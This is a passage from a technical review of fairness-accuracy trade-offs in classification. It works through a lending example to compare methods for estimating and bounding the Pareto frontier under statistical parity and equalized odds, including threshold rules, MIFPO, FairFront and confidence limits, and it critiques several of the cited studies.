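Both papers print the update backwards, lowering the upper end of the interval when the gap is still too large. In this example, Sharma and colleagues' printed version would move to t = 0.5, where the bank approves all of group 0 and nobody in group 1. Their version also stops as soon as the absolute gap is within the tolerance, so even with the update corrected, it would stop at the second trial, where the error is 30.70%, higher than at exact parity. The search has to compare the signed gap with δ.

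Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimated error and gap approach the true values as the sample grows. Their worst-case bound requires about 860,000 people in the second part alone to estimate the error within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Small groups need more data because the threshold shift is t/(2p_a), so a given error in the group's share p_a changes the shift more when p_a is small. If a group makes up 10% of applicants but 9% of the sample, its shift at t = 0.05 is 0.28 instead of 0.25.

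The guarantee covers a value of t fixed in advance, or a fixed grid of values, but not the bisection. Bisection picks each t using gaps estimated from the same data, so it may settle on a value whose gap looks right only by chance. Sharma and colleagues think a guarantee for all values of t at once may be possible, since the rules vary in only one parameter, but they haven't proved one. A fixed grid avoids the problem and adds almost no computing time, because each trial is so quick. The bank could also run the bisection on the first part of the data and use the second part only to measure the result.

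### Tests on three datasets

Sharma and colleagues compared their estimate with four other methods over five runs: the reductions method; OxonFair, which adjusts a trained model's thresholds on validation data; Fairret, which adds smooth fairness penalties to the training loss; and MIFPO, which, like their method, computes a frontier from predicted probabilities.

The first dataset was artificial, with 100 normally distributed features and known class probabilities. The second was CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. Sharma and colleagues used the share of people who chose a category as its soft label. Because no standard fairness dataset has soft labels, they grouped the ten categories in two ways, such as animals against artefacts and odd against even category numbers, and treated one grouping as the label and the other as the sensitive attribute.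 The third dataset was Adult, with soft labels from a logistic regression.

Their estimated curve was below those of the reductions method, OxonFair and Fairret on all three datasets, and it varied least between runs. MIFPO's curve was lower still in almost all the tests with statistical parity. Several competing methods had errors well above the lowest possible even without a parity constraint, which Sharma and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting.

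The artificial data provide the strongest evidence, because their soft labels are exact. A low curve on the Adult dataset proves little, because an overconfident logistic regression would produce a low curve that no classifier can reach.

### MIFPO and the claim that it computes a different limit

Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, designed MIFPO to find the frontier for representations, which replace each person's features in all later predictions. They measure unfairness as the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, and performance as the lowest error of any classifier that uses the representation. The method has three steps:

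1. For each group, train a model to predict the class probability and calibrate it. Kozdoba and colleagues used boosted decision trees.
2. Sort each group's predicted probabilities into L bins.
3. Search for the representation of these bins that has the lowest error at a given distance γ.

Two theorems simplify the search. People in the same group with the same class probability can share a representation without any loss, so the bins can replace the original features. Each point in an optimal representation also needs to draw on at most one bin from each group. The remaining task is to choose how much of each group 0 bin to pair with each group 1 bin. Kozdoba and colleagues allow ten points per pair, or 4,000 points with 20 bins per group. At exact parity this is a linear programme, which standard software solves. At other distances the problem can have many local minima, and their solver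 may not find the global one.

Sharma and colleagues explain MIFPO's lower curve by saying that it optimises a different lower bound, not the true trade-off. For prediction error, this can't be right about the population curves, because they coincide. The proof, which Kozdoba and colleagues give in an appendix, has two directions:

- **From classifier to representation.** A yes/no prediction is itself a representation with two values. Its total variation distance equals the classifier's parity gap, and the best prediction made from it has at most the classifier's error.
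- **From representation to classifier.** Take the most accurate classifier that uses a given representation. Total variation covers every set of values, including the set that the classifier approves, so the classifier's gap is at most γ.

Neither curve can be below the other, so the difference in the experiments must come from discretisation or estimation. A solver that missed the global minimum would raise MIFPO's curve, so it can't explain a lower one. Both methods also used the same soft labels.

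Binning is a plausible cause. Kozdoba and colleagues usually give the bins evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. With ten equal-width bins, this treats everyone with a probability below 0.1 as a certain "no" and everyone above 0.9 as a certain "yes", and it also moves the probabilities in the other bins away from 1/2. In the worked example, this alone would lower the unconstrained error from 28.75% to 26.4%. Ties may also matter on CIFAR-10H, where an average of about 50 judgements can take only about 50 values. MIFPO can split tied cases at random, which Sharma and colleagues' thresholds can't do.

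Their practical warning is still partly valid, since a classifier's distance from MIFPO's curve may partly reflect binning. This applies to Kozdoba and colleagues' comparison on Adult, COMPAS and law-school data, where two common fair classifiers were well short of the MIFPO curve. For yes/no predictions, the threshold rule is also much simpler, with one parameter to search instead of thousands of variables. MIFPO is more useful for other measures of performance, such as entropy, to which this equivalence doesn't apply.

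### How wrong probabilities distort the curve

Suppose the bank's model in the worked example ranks applicants correctly but is overconfident, so that it doubles each probability's distance from 1/2, up to the limits of 0 and 1. It predicts 0.7 when the truth is 0.6, and 1 when the truth is 0.9. An underconfident model might halve the distances instead. The soft-label estimator would give these results:

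| Predicted probabilities | Estimated error, no limit | Estimated error at parity | Estimated cost of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28.75% | 30.00% | 1.25 points |
| Overconfident | 15.63% | 18.13% | 2.50 points |
| Underconfident | 39.38% | 40.00% | 0.63 points |

The overconfident model understates the error at parity by about 12 points and doubles the estimated increase in error from imposing parity. Both distortions arise because decisions look safer than they are, which makes the estimated error too low and makes reversing a decision look more harmful than it is. The decisions are identical in all three rows, with true errors of 28.75% and 30.00%, because the search ends at the same applicants.

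The decisions do change when the model's errors differ between the groups. If its predicted probabilities are 0.1 too low for everyone in group 0 and correct for group 1, the search still achieves parity, but it approves 43.75% of each group instead of 50%. The true error is then 30.31%, slightly above the lowest possible.

Averages of a few people's judgements are similarly overconfident. If an image is a toss-up, with a class probability of 0.5, three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time, and the average of min(c, 1 − c) is 0.25 instead of 0.5. With a single annotator, it is always zero. Ushio and colleagues prove that estimates from averaged hard labels never overstate the lowest unconstrained error in expectation. With m annotators, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m for clear cases but only 1/√m for close calls. For CIFAR-10H sorted into animals and other objects, they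 show that the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with 56 points under an earlier bound.

Calibration removes these distortions but doesn't guarantee the right curve. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two equally common classes that the features separate perfectly. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but the minimum error estimated from its predictions is 50%, when the true minimum is zero.

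Calibration within each group ensures that the computed error is not too low, apart from sampling error. If 70% of the group 0 applicants with a prediction of 0.7 repay, then 0.7 is their true probability of repaying, given only the prediction and the group. The computed curve is the best possible for a bank that sees only those two things, and a bank that has more information as well can always match it. A calibrated but crude model therefore gives an achievable curve that may be too high, while an overconfident model can give an unachievable one.

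### Checking the probabilities against real labels

The bank can detect miscalibration with labelled records that it used neither to train the model nor to calibrate it. Within each group, it sorts people by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of positive labels. It then applies the thresholds for several values of t and compares the error calculated from the probabilities with the error rate it counts from the labels. For the overconfident model above, the calculated error without a limit is 15.63%, but about 28.75% of the decisions would be wrong. With 2,000 records, chance would rarely move the counted rate by more than two percentage points. The bank still needs the comparison by bands, because overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in the other can cancel out in the overall error.

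These checks won't detect a model that is calibrated but crude. A better classifier can expose the problem if its error is below the estimated minimum, because no classifier's true error can be below the minimum possible error. On CIFAR-10H, Ushio and colleagues found that the estimated minimum was higher than the 0.05% test error of an existing neural network. They attribute this to how people labelled the images. The creators of the original dataset searched for full-sized pictures of each category and then shrank them, while the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken versions and were less certain. Sharma and colleagues used the same soft labels, so their CIFAR-10H curve may also be too high.

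Ushio and colleagues correct such soft labels with isotonic calibration, which needs one hard label per case. The method sorts the cases by soft label, then replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence that has the smallest squared distance from the hard labels. If the original soft labels put the cases in the right order, the estimated minimum error approaches the true one as the sample grows. The bound on the estimation error shrinks at a rate of 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of cases, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

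The choice of calibration method affects the estimated error. Ushio and colleagues compared ten versions on six datasets by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether the estimated error rose as it should. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, were among the best on most datasets. On a set of clothing images, beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling, had a penalty 37 times that of isotonic calibration.

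Sharma and colleagues' theory covers only the unconstrained error, and they leave its extension to parity for future work. A bank that uses isotonic calibration to compute a parity curve should calibrate each group separately, since the thresholds depend on each group's probabilities. Isotonic calibration also gives many people the same probability, so the bank will often need a lottery among those tied at the threshold to reach a particular parity gap.

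## Bounding the accuracy that no model can exceed

A bank that has traced a curve knows how accurate its models are, but not whether a better method would produce more accurate ones. To find out, it needs an outer bound, an accuracy that no model can exceed at a given parity gap. The best possible curve lies between the outer bound and the best models trained so far. If a model is right 68% of the time at exact parity and the bound there is 71%, better methods can gain at most 3 percentage points.

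Training an accurate model that satisfies parity shows that parity can be achieved with little loss of accuracy. Showing that the loss must be large requires a proven upper bound on the accuracy of every model that satisfies parity. If an unconstrained model is right 75% of the time and no model with parity can exceed 72%, parity lowers accuracy by at least 3 points. An upper bound that stays level as the allowed disparity shrinks is not evidence that parity can be achieved without losing accuracy, because the bound may be loose.

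### Counts instead of models

Nobody can search through all possible models, but a model's error and parity gap depend on only eight numbers. A confusion matrix sorts a group's members by label and prediction. In lending, the true positives (TP) are borrowers who repay and were approved, and the false negatives (FN) would have repaid but were refused. The false positives (FP) were approved and default, and the true negatives (TN) were refused and would have defaulted. With each number written as a share of all applicants, and p_a as group a's share,

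accuracy = TP₀ + TN₀ + TP₁ + TN₁

gap = | (TP₁ + FP₁)/p₁ − (TP₀ + FP₀)/p₀ |

*FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) calls the two stacked matrices the fairness-confusion tensor. Accuracy is linear in the tensor's entries, and so is the difference in approval rates between groups, whose absolute value is the gap. Finding the highest accuracy at a given tolerance is therefore a small convex problem, which standard software solves almost instantly. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are also linear. Some other conditions, such as requiring approved borrowers to repay at the same rate in each group, are quadratic.

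The difficulty is determining which matrices a model could produce. A bound that also allows matrices that no model could produce is still valid, but it is too high.

### Allowing any confusion matrix

Kim and colleagues' model-agnostic bound requires only that each group's confusion matrix contain the right numbers of positive and negative labels. In the worked example, where the groups are equal in size and 40% of one and 60% of the other would repay, the bound allows 90% accuracy at exact parity, but the true maximum is 70%.

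The bound is so high because it always permits the perfect predictor's matrix, whatever the features are. It therefore gives the same straight line as for the bank that knows who will repay. The bound would be the same 90% for a bank whose features were pure noise. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with features that are unrelated to both group and label. Predictions based on such features must have the same distribution whatever a person's group or label, which rules out nearly all the matrices that the model-agnostic bound allows.

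Under this bound, the error is at least the smaller group's population share times the amount by which the difference in base rates exceeds the parity gap. Women make up about a third of Adult and the base rates differ by 19.7 points, so the minimum error at exact parity is about 6.5%. Ordinary models trained on Adult without any constraint already have an error of about 15%. Taufiq and colleagues computed the model-agnostic curve on Adult and found it completely uninformative.

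Kim and colleagues recognize the problem and advise reading the curve as the amount a fairness constraint adds to the Bayes error, the lowest error possible without the constraint. They put the Bayes error at about 12% for Adult. But in the worked example, this reading doesn't give a valid upper bound on accuracy. The model-agnostic curve rises by 10 points at exact parity, and adding this to the Bayes error of 28.75% gives an error of 38.75%, or an accuracy of 61.25%. The group thresholds reach 70%.

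### Flipping a finished model's decisions

Kim and colleagues also offer a model-specific curve. It covers only the matrices that can result from randomly flipping a trained classifier's decisions, with separate flipping rates for each group.

These matrices are attainable, but the curve can be too low. Suppose the bank in the worked example starts from its unconstrained rule. To reach parity by flipping, it has to randomly approve refused members of group 0, whose average class probability is 0.25, or randomly refuse approved members of group 1, whose average is 0.75. Its accuracy falls to 65%, whereas moving the thresholds would keep it at 70%.

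In *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) prove a similar result for equalized odds. They assume that in each group, the true-positive rate is a concave function of the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Compared with any solution based on flipping, a combination of flips and thresholds can then lower both groups' false-positive rates by the same amount, which raises accuracy without changing the differences between the groups.

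The permitted region depends on the data used to compute it, so a correction fitted on training data may be unable to reach a solution found on test data.

In experiments, this curve has fallen on both sides of the attainable points. Taufiq and colleagues started from a logistic regression on the Adult dataset, and none of the methods they tested reached the curve. Chai and colleagues computed it on training data, and several methods exceeded it. Because the curve can err in either direction, it can't serve as an outer bound.

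### Capping each group's accuracy

Chai and colleagues replace the flipping region with caps on accuracy. Their bound is meant for one model architecture and permits any pair of confusion matrices that meets two conditions:

- The overall accuracy is no higher than that of a model trained without a fairness constraint.
- Each group's accuracy is no higher than the better of two unconstrained models, one trained on everybody and one trained on that group alone.

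The reasoning is that a constraint cannot improve an optimum. But real training runs fall short of the optimum, so a fairness penalty might happen to improve one of them. Chai and colleagues reduce this risk by training from several random starting points, but the caps are still estimates.

In the worked example, the unconstrained rule is right 71.25% of the time in each group. The capped bound at exact parity is also 71.25%, so it shows no cost, although the true cost is 1.25 points. The reason is visible in the confusion matrix of group 0, here for 1,600 applicants:

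| Decisions in group 0 | TP | FN | FP | TN | Approved | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained rule | 390 | 250 | 210 | 750 | 600 | 1,140 |
| Capped bound at parity | 490 | 150 | 310 | 650 | 800 | 1,140 |
| Best real rule at parity | 480 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 800 | 1,120 |

Parity requires 200 more approvals. The unconstrained rule has already approved everyone with a repayment probability above 0.5. The best 200 applicants left have probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, so only 90 of them repay. The capped bound instead assumes that 100 repay and 100 default, which would leave the number of correct decisions unchanged. This assumption is possible because the caps restrict how many mistakes the bank makes, but not how it divides them between false positives and false negatives.

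This weakness extends beyond the example. By the reasoning behind Zhao and Gordon's bound, the caps are informative at exact parity only if the two groups' unconstrained error rates add up to less than the difference in base rates. In the example, the error rates add up to 57.5 points and the base rates differ by 20.

By the same arithmetic, Chai and colleagues' constraints as printed should give a flat parity curve on Adult. Their unconstrained network was 85.2% accurate and men make up two thirds of the data, so the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 22 percentage points, more than the 19.7-point difference in base rates. Yet they report that their parity frontier falls noticeably as the tolerance tightens, which the printed constraints can't explain on Adult.

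For equalized odds, they report an almost flat frontier and conclude that this condition need not reduce accuracy. The flat curve is weak evidence for that conclusion, because in the worked example the capped bound for equalized odds is also 71.25%, but the best real rule reaches only 70.7%.

Chai and colleagues also tested a method of their own, which retrains only the last layer of a network and gives each group a separate offset. They used Adult, COMPAS, CelebA (photographs of celebrities, labelled as attractive or not) and a survey of drug use with three possible labels. These are their averages over three runs for statistical parity:

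| Dataset | Accuracy, unconstrained | Gap | Accuracy, retrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.2% | 17.7 points | 83.6% | 3.0 points |
| COMPAS | 65.6% | 22.9 points | 64.2% | 1.3 points |
| CelebA | 82.7% | 18.6 points | 81.2% | 2.9 points |
| Drug survey | 70.6% | 26.3 points | 66.5% | 5.7 points |

If the unconstrained accuracy is close to the best that the architecture can do, even a flat bound shows that no other way of training it for parity can gain more than about 1.5 points on the first three datasets, or about 4 points on the drug survey. The smaller margins are uncertain because the unconstrained accuracies varied by 0.3 to 1.2 points between runs.

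### Only what the features can produce

Wang and colleagues include only confusion matrices that some classifier could produce from the available features. They call the resulting curve FairFront. In the worked example, this condition gives the true maximum accuracy of 70% at exact parity.

To decide which matrices qualify, they use a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953. It compares two sources of information about the same unknown fact. Random processing can turn the first source into the second exactly when the first is at least as useful in every decision problem. Here the unknown fact is a person's group and label, the first source is their features, and the second is the model's prediction. A classifier turns features into predictions, so someone who sees only the prediction can't do better at any decision than someone who sees the features.

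This rules out the capped bound's matrix in the table. Suppose approving a member of group 0 earns 3 units if they repay and loses 2 if they default, while every other decision earns nothing. Approval then breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.4. A player who sees the features does best by approving everyone above 0.4, which earns 480 × 3 − 320 × 2 = 800 units. Following predictions with the capped bound's matrix would earn 490 × 3 − 310 × 2 = 850, which is more than any classifier using those features can earn.

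In Wang and colleagues' theorem, a game offers k actions, and action i earns a_i(s, y) when the person belongs to group s and has label y. A matrix is feasible exactly when every such game satisfies

Σ_ŷ max_i Σ_(s,y) a_i(s, y) P(s, y, ŷ) ≤ E[ max_i Σ_(s,y) a_i(s, y) P(s, y | X) ]

The left side is the best average payoff for someone who sees only the prediction ŷ, and the right side is the best average payoff for someone who sees the features X.

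There are infinitely many games, so the algorithm adds them one at a time:

1. Train a model to estimate P(s, y | X), the probability of each combination of group and label given the features.
2. Find the most accurate matrices that meet the fairness tolerance and all the constraints collected so far. In the first round there are none.
3. Search for the game that these matrices violate most.
4. If no game is violated, stop. Otherwise add that game as a constraint and return to step 2.

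With two groups and two labels, step 2 has only eight variables. Each round can only lower the result, and every intermediate result is an outer bound, so stopping early gives a valid but looser bound. The same holds if step 3, which is not a convex problem, misses the worst violation. Wang and colleagues proved that the procedure converges for a given k, and they conjecture that k need not exceed the number of groups times the number of labels.

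When a bank can use the protected attribute to make yes/no decisions about two groups, the threshold rule is a simpler way to get the same frontier. FairFront is more useful when there are several groups or labels, when the classifier is not allowed to use the attribute, or when several fairness conditions apply at once.

The bounds differ a good deal in how they would judge the same model. Suppose the bank has a model with 68% accuracy at exact parity:

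| Permitted matrices | Accuracy, no limit | Accuracy at exact parity | Apparent shortfall of the 68% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any with the right numbers of labels | 100% | 90% | 22 points |
| Group accuracies capped | 71.25% | 71.25% | 3.25 points |
| Producible from the features | 71.25% | 70% | 2 points |

FairFront's result is tighter but needs much more information. Chai and colleagues object that the joint probabilities in step 1 are hard to estimate and that errors in them can move the frontier a lot. Wang and colleagues also list this source of error, along with the finite sample used for the average on the right side of the condition. Overconfident probabilities make the result too optimistic, as they do for the curve computed from soft labels, but here that only loosens the bound. Calibrated but crude probabilities are more harmful, because the computed "bound" can then fall below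 the accuracy a better classifier achieves.

### How close existing methods come

Wang and colleagues compared FairFront with existing methods on Adult and COMPAS, and repeated the comparison on German Credit and HSLS. German Credit contains loan records, grouped by whether the applicant was over or under 25. HSLS is a study of American high-school students in four racial groups, and the task is to predict which of five bands a student's mathematics score falls in. The researchers ran the algorithm for 20 rounds, using games with six actions.

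The main figures use equalized odds, not statistical parity. Unfairness in them is the largest difference between groups in the chance of receiving a given prediction, among people with the same true label. Statistical parity appears only in an additional HSLS test, which combines it with equalized odds and a requirement of equal accuracy.

After one round, before any game had become a constraint, the bound was close to 100% accuracy at every tolerance. The model-agnostic approach gives the same result, since a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds. The final bound was much lower. On Adult and COMPAS, the reductions method and FairProjection, which corrects a trained model's probabilities, came close to the final bound, whether they started from a classifier that approximated the best unconstrained one or from an ordinary random forest. Results on German Credit and HSLS were similar.

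Wang and colleagues conclude that new methods can add little on standard tabular datasets when data are plentiful. Their design makes this result easier to get than it would be in practice. They trained each method on the entire dataset and drew the test cases from the same records, which removes the problem of generalising to new people. They also used only a handful of features and grouped some of them into broad bands, such as five-year age groups. The bound therefore applies only to classifiers that use these coarse features, and a bank with the exact values might do better. Within those limits, the small gap between the bound and the trained models is still strong evidence, because the true frontier lies between them.

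### Erasing one group's data

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues deleted features at random. They deleted each feature with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for women in Adult and African-American defendants in COMPAS, and always 10% for the other group in each dataset. They replaced each missing value with the feature's most common value, then recomputed the bound and retrained the reductions method.

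Both the outer bound and the trained models' accuracy fell as the imbalance grew. Outcomes in the first group became harder to predict, and because equalized odds requires similar error rates in both groups, predictions for the other group became less accurate too. Since the bound itself fell, no training method could have avoided this loss of accuracy.

The result doesn't directly apply to statistical parity. Erasing features lowers the best accuracy at every tolerance, but it could also reduce the accuracy lost by requiring parity, as in the earlier comparison of better- and worse-informed banks.

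### What belongs to the data and what to the model

Wang and colleagues use these experiments to support their division between aleatoric discrimination, which the frontier measures, and epistemic discrimination, which is how far a model falls short of the frontier. They borrowed the terms from research on uncertainty, where more knowledge can remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The division is meant to guide spending. If one group's records have many more missing values, the bank should collect better data before it tries a more complex model. If the model fits one group poorly, more records of the same kind won't help.

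The division assumes that the features and labels are fixed before modelling starts. In the missing-data test, replacing every missing value with the most common one hides which values were missing. A different treatment, such as flagging them, would keep more information and could raise the frontier. Part of the same accuracy loss would then count as the result of a modelling choice.

The word "discrimination" also covers more than differences between groups. In the worked example, the error at exact parity is 30 points, and 28.75 of those would remain without any fairness condition.

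The measured epistemic part also depends on how tight the bound is. The 68% model in the table has a true shortfall of 2 points, but someone using the model-agnostic bound would attribute 22 points to its developers.

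## How uncertain an estimated curve is

A bank can't know that a model's accuracy is exactly 68%, because it measures the model on a sample. Four kinds of error separate a measured curve from the true one:

- **Few test cases** make each model's measured error and gap imprecise, in either direction.
- **Few training cases** produce worse models, which raises the curve when error is on the vertical axis.
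- **Imperfect optimisation** also raises the curve, because training can miss the best model even with plenty of data.
- **Selection** lowers the curve. If the bank picks the best points on the same data that scores them, it partly picks the luckiest ones.

The last three don't reliably cancel, so a curve that looks reasonable may still be wrong.

### Few test cases

Suppose the bank tests a model on 4,884 people, a tenth of the Adult dataset. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any model and any population, gives a 95% interval for accuracy of

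± √( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 4,884) ) = ±1.9 points

The usual normal approximation gives ±1.0 point for a model that is right 85% of the time. Both widths shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving them takes four times as many cases. These intervals are wide for measuring the trade-off, since retraining for parity lowered accuracy on Adult by only 1.6 points in the experiment by Chai and colleagues.

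The parity gap is harder to measure, because its precision depends mostly on the smaller group. If the groups have n₁ and n₀ test cases and selection rates s₁ and s₀, the standard error of the signed gap is

√( s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₀(1 − s₀)/n₀ )

With groups of 3,000 and 1,500, both selected at 20%, this is 1.3 points, and the 95% interval is ±2.5 points. Taking the absolute value then adds a bias, because chance differences in either direction count as positive gaps:

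| True gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 point |
| 1 point | 1.3 points |
| 2 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 points | 5.0 points |

A measured curve may therefore seem to stop short of exact parity even when the models have reached it. The bank can avoid this by computing the interval for the signed gap and only then converting to absolute values. An interval from −1.5 to 3.5 points becomes 0 to 3.5.

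Testing equal numbers from each group also reduces the uncertainty. If a minority makes up 10% of 4,500 test cases, the standard error of the gap is 2.0 points, but it falls to 1.2 points with 2,250 people from each group. The bank must then reweight the groups to their population shares when it calculates overall accuracy. To measure the gap to within one point, it would need about 12,300 people in each group.

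### Picking the winners on the test data

Now suppose the bank has trained 40 equally accurate models, any two of which disagree on a tenth of applicants. It tests them all on the same 4,884 people and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score is about 0.7 percentage points above the model's true accuracy. This bias would be larger if the models disagreed more often or if there were more of them.

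Discarding dominated models biases both measures at once, so the surviving points lie too close to the ideal corner of the graph. When the bank scores the surviving models on new data, some will turn out to be dominated. It should still report all of them, because discarding the dominated ones would bring the bias back.

### Few training cases

In the earlier test of the plug-in rule on artificial data, accuracy was visibly below the best possible only at exact parity. This could mean that a parity constraint makes a classifier harder to learn.

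Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, studied this with a minimax bound, which is the smallest worst-case loss that any method can guarantee over a stated class of populations. They couldn't simply use the extra error compared with the best permitted classifier, because a classifier that exceeds the tolerance δ may have a lower error than that one. They therefore charge for the excess:

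loss = extra error + t × (signed gap − δ)

Here t is the Lagrange multiplier on the gap constraint at that tolerance, as in the threshold rule. The loss is never negative, and for a classifier within the tolerance it is at most the extra error.

The answer depends on whether the constraint changes the best rule. If every unconstrained optimum already meets the tolerance, both thresholds stay at 1/2 and the bound is the same as in ordinary classification. That also holds if the bank can meet the tolerance just by choosing how to treat people with a class probability of exactly 1/2. When the thresholds do have to move, and the gap changes smoothly with t, the loss with n training cases is at least a constant times

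n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ))

In this formula, d is the number of features, β measures how smoothly the class probability varies with them, and γ measures how few people are near the thresholds. The first term is the usual error from estimating class probabilities, and the second is the error from locating the thresholds.

A rough argument shows where the second term comes from. With n people, the bank measures the gap to within about 1/√n. The share of people within a small distance ε of a threshold is about ε^γ, so an error of 1/√n in the gap misplaces the threshold by about n^(−1/(2γ)). The share of wrong decisions is then about 1/√n, and each adds a loss of about n^(−1/(2γ)). Multiplying this share by the loss gives the second term.

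In the worked example with uniform class probabilities, γ is 1. With ten features and β = 1, a hundred times more data divides the first term by about 2 and the second by 100, so the thresholds are easier to estimate. The second term dominates only when γ is above 1 + d/(2β), which is 6 here. In that case, almost no applicants are near the thresholds, so the bank can move the thresholds a long way without changing the gap much, which makes t hard to find. If many identical applicants are exactly at a threshold, however, the gap jumps there and t is easy to find.

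Parity thus rarely changes how fast a classifier improves with more data. But the result doesn't determine the constants in these rates, so a bank with few records from one group may still need far more data than the exponents suggest.

Zeng and colleagues also built a method that attains the bound and ran it 1,000 times on Adult. With a tolerance of zero, the measured gap averaged 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The absolute-value bias can't explain this alone, because chance variation around a true gap of zero would give a standard deviation of about 0.6. At tolerances from 2 to 14 points, the measured gap was always 0.4 to 0.7 points below the tolerance. Both results would occur if the method consistently reduced the gap by about that much more than required, since an overshoot past zero is measured as a positive gap.

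### One network for the whole curve

Taufiq and colleagues set out to put limits around the curve for neural networks without training dozens of them. They adapted a technique called You Only Train Once, in which a single network takes the penalty weight λ as an extra input:

1. At each training step, draw a value of λ at random.
2. Feed it to special layers that rescale and shift the network's internal signals according to λ.
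3. Adjust the network to reduce the prediction loss + λ × surrogate gap for that λ.
4. After training, enter any λ to get the corresponding classifier.

Varying λ over its range traces the whole curve. In theory, a large enough network does as well at every λ as one trained for that value alone. It is hard to check whether a given network is large enough, so the method has to allow for one that is too small.

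### Limits above and below the curve

Both limits use a calibration set, labelled data kept out of training. The upper limit relies on the fact that any existing model's combination of accuracy and gap is attainable. Taufiq and colleagues compute a lower confidence limit for the network's accuracy at some λ and an upper one for its gap, each with 97.5% confidence. With at least 95% confidence, the smallest gap attainable at the lower limit for accuracy is no more than the upper limit for the gap. This holds however badly the network was trained, although a bad network gives a loose limit.

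A lower limit on the curve must also account for the possibility that some other network might have the same accuracy and a smaller gap. Let Δ be the amount by which the trained network's gap exceeds the smallest gap attainable at its accuracy. The lower limit on the curve is then the lower confidence limit for the trained network's gap, minus Δ.

Suppose the network is right for 84% of 4,500 applicants and selects 24% of a group of 3,000 and 16% of a group of 1,500, a gap of 8 points. The limits are:

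| Type of interval | Upper limit on the curve | Lower limit on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 15.0 points at 82.0% accuracy | 1.0 point − Δ at 86.0% accuracy |
| Normal approximation | 10.4 points at 82.9% accuracy | 5.6 points − Δ at 85.1% accuracy |

To compute the Hoeffding limits for the gap, the study paired each member of the smaller group with a random member of the larger one and averaged the differences between their decisions. This left half of the larger group unused. Computing a separate interval for each group and adding the widths would give a slightly narrower interval here, ±6.5 points instead of ±7.0, but a wider one for groups of equal size. The study also used Bernstein's inequality, which is valid at any sample size, and the bootstrap, which resamples the data and is only approximately valid.

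Δ is unknown, so Taufiq and colleagues estimate it by training a few more networks, usually two, in the ordinary way at random values of λ. If any of them beats the main network on the calibration data, they shift the whole lower limit down by the largest difference. This check is sensible but can't guarantee the limit, because the extra networks may also fall short of the best network. A theorem shows that Δ shrinks as the training set grows, but it assumes that training finds the smallest measured gap at the required measured accuracy, whereas real training minimises a smooth substitute.

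The 95% guarantee also applies to only one λ at a time, so it may not hold if a bank compares 20 settings on the calibration data and picks the most convenient one. To cover all 20, the bank can split the 5% chance of error among them, which widens the Hoeffding limit for accuracy from 2.0 to 2.7 points.

### Results on four datasets

Taufiq and colleagues ran experiments on Adult, COMPAS, the CelebA photographs and Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. For each dataset, they traced curves for parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and used a tenth of the data for calibration.

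The curves had different shapes. On Adult and COMPAS, the smallest attainable parity gap grew gradually with accuracy. On CelebA, it stayed low until accuracy passed 90%, then rose sharply. Near-perfect fairness was much easier to reach on Jigsaw than on COMPAS. Applying the same parity tolerance to all four datasets would therefore mean giving up very different amounts of accuracy.

They then tested existing methods by counting how many of each method's points lay above the upper limit, and so were probably worse than necessary:

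| Method | All datasets and fairness measures | The same, allowing for each point's own sampling error | Parity on Adult only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% | 91% |
| Correction of a finished model | 35% | 23% | 67% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 33% | 25% | 73% |
| Reductions | 21% | 18% | 87% |
| Linear penalty | 14% | 11% | 40% |
| Kernel-density penalty | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Separately trained networks | 2% | 2% | 3% |

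The kernel-density penalty smooths the distribution of scores to approximate the true gap. It did about as well as ordinary networks trained separately for each λ.

The first column pools three fairness measures and four datasets, so it is a poor guide to parity. The reductions method does fairly well in that column, but on Adult with parity alone, 87% of its points were above the limit. Part of that increase may come from the type of interval, since the last column uses the bootstrap and the first uses Bernstein's wider limits. The second column shows how much the results depend on test error. When the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in each method's own scores, the share for adversarial training fell by more than half.

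The Adult results also show why the lower limit needs Δ. Without it, a quarter of the separately trained networks and a third of the linear-penalty models had parity gaps below the limit, so the single network had missed better solutions. Using two extra networks lowered the limit enough that no model fell below it, and using five made no difference. Only 2 of the 12 curves needed the correction.

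The single network took about 105 minutes to train. A typical rival method needed 40 models, each taking roughly 100 minutes, so the single network cut training time almost 40-fold.

A bank often knows the sensitive attribute for only a few people. Filling in the rest with a model's guesses gave badly wrong intervals when the guesses were less than 90% accurate. Taufiq and colleagues measured the parity gap using guessed attributes on a large sample (2,500 people for the Adult dataset), then used 50 people with known attributes to estimate how far the guesses had distorted it. Adding the intervals for these two estimates gave a wider but much more reliable interval.

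### Frontiers that measure a different kind of fairness

Economists have developed a separate theory of estimated frontiers, starting from one that Liang, Lu, Mu and Okumura defined in *Algorithm Design* (2026). A rule is on that frontier if no other rule does at least as well on three measures and better on at least one. The measures are the error in each group and the absolute difference between the two errors. The theory's results are easy to misapply because this difference isn't the parity gap. In the worked example with uniform class probabilities, the unconstrained rule has an error of 28.75% in both groups. It is therefore perfectly fair by this standard, and the whole frontier is a single point, even though the selection rates differ by 25 points.

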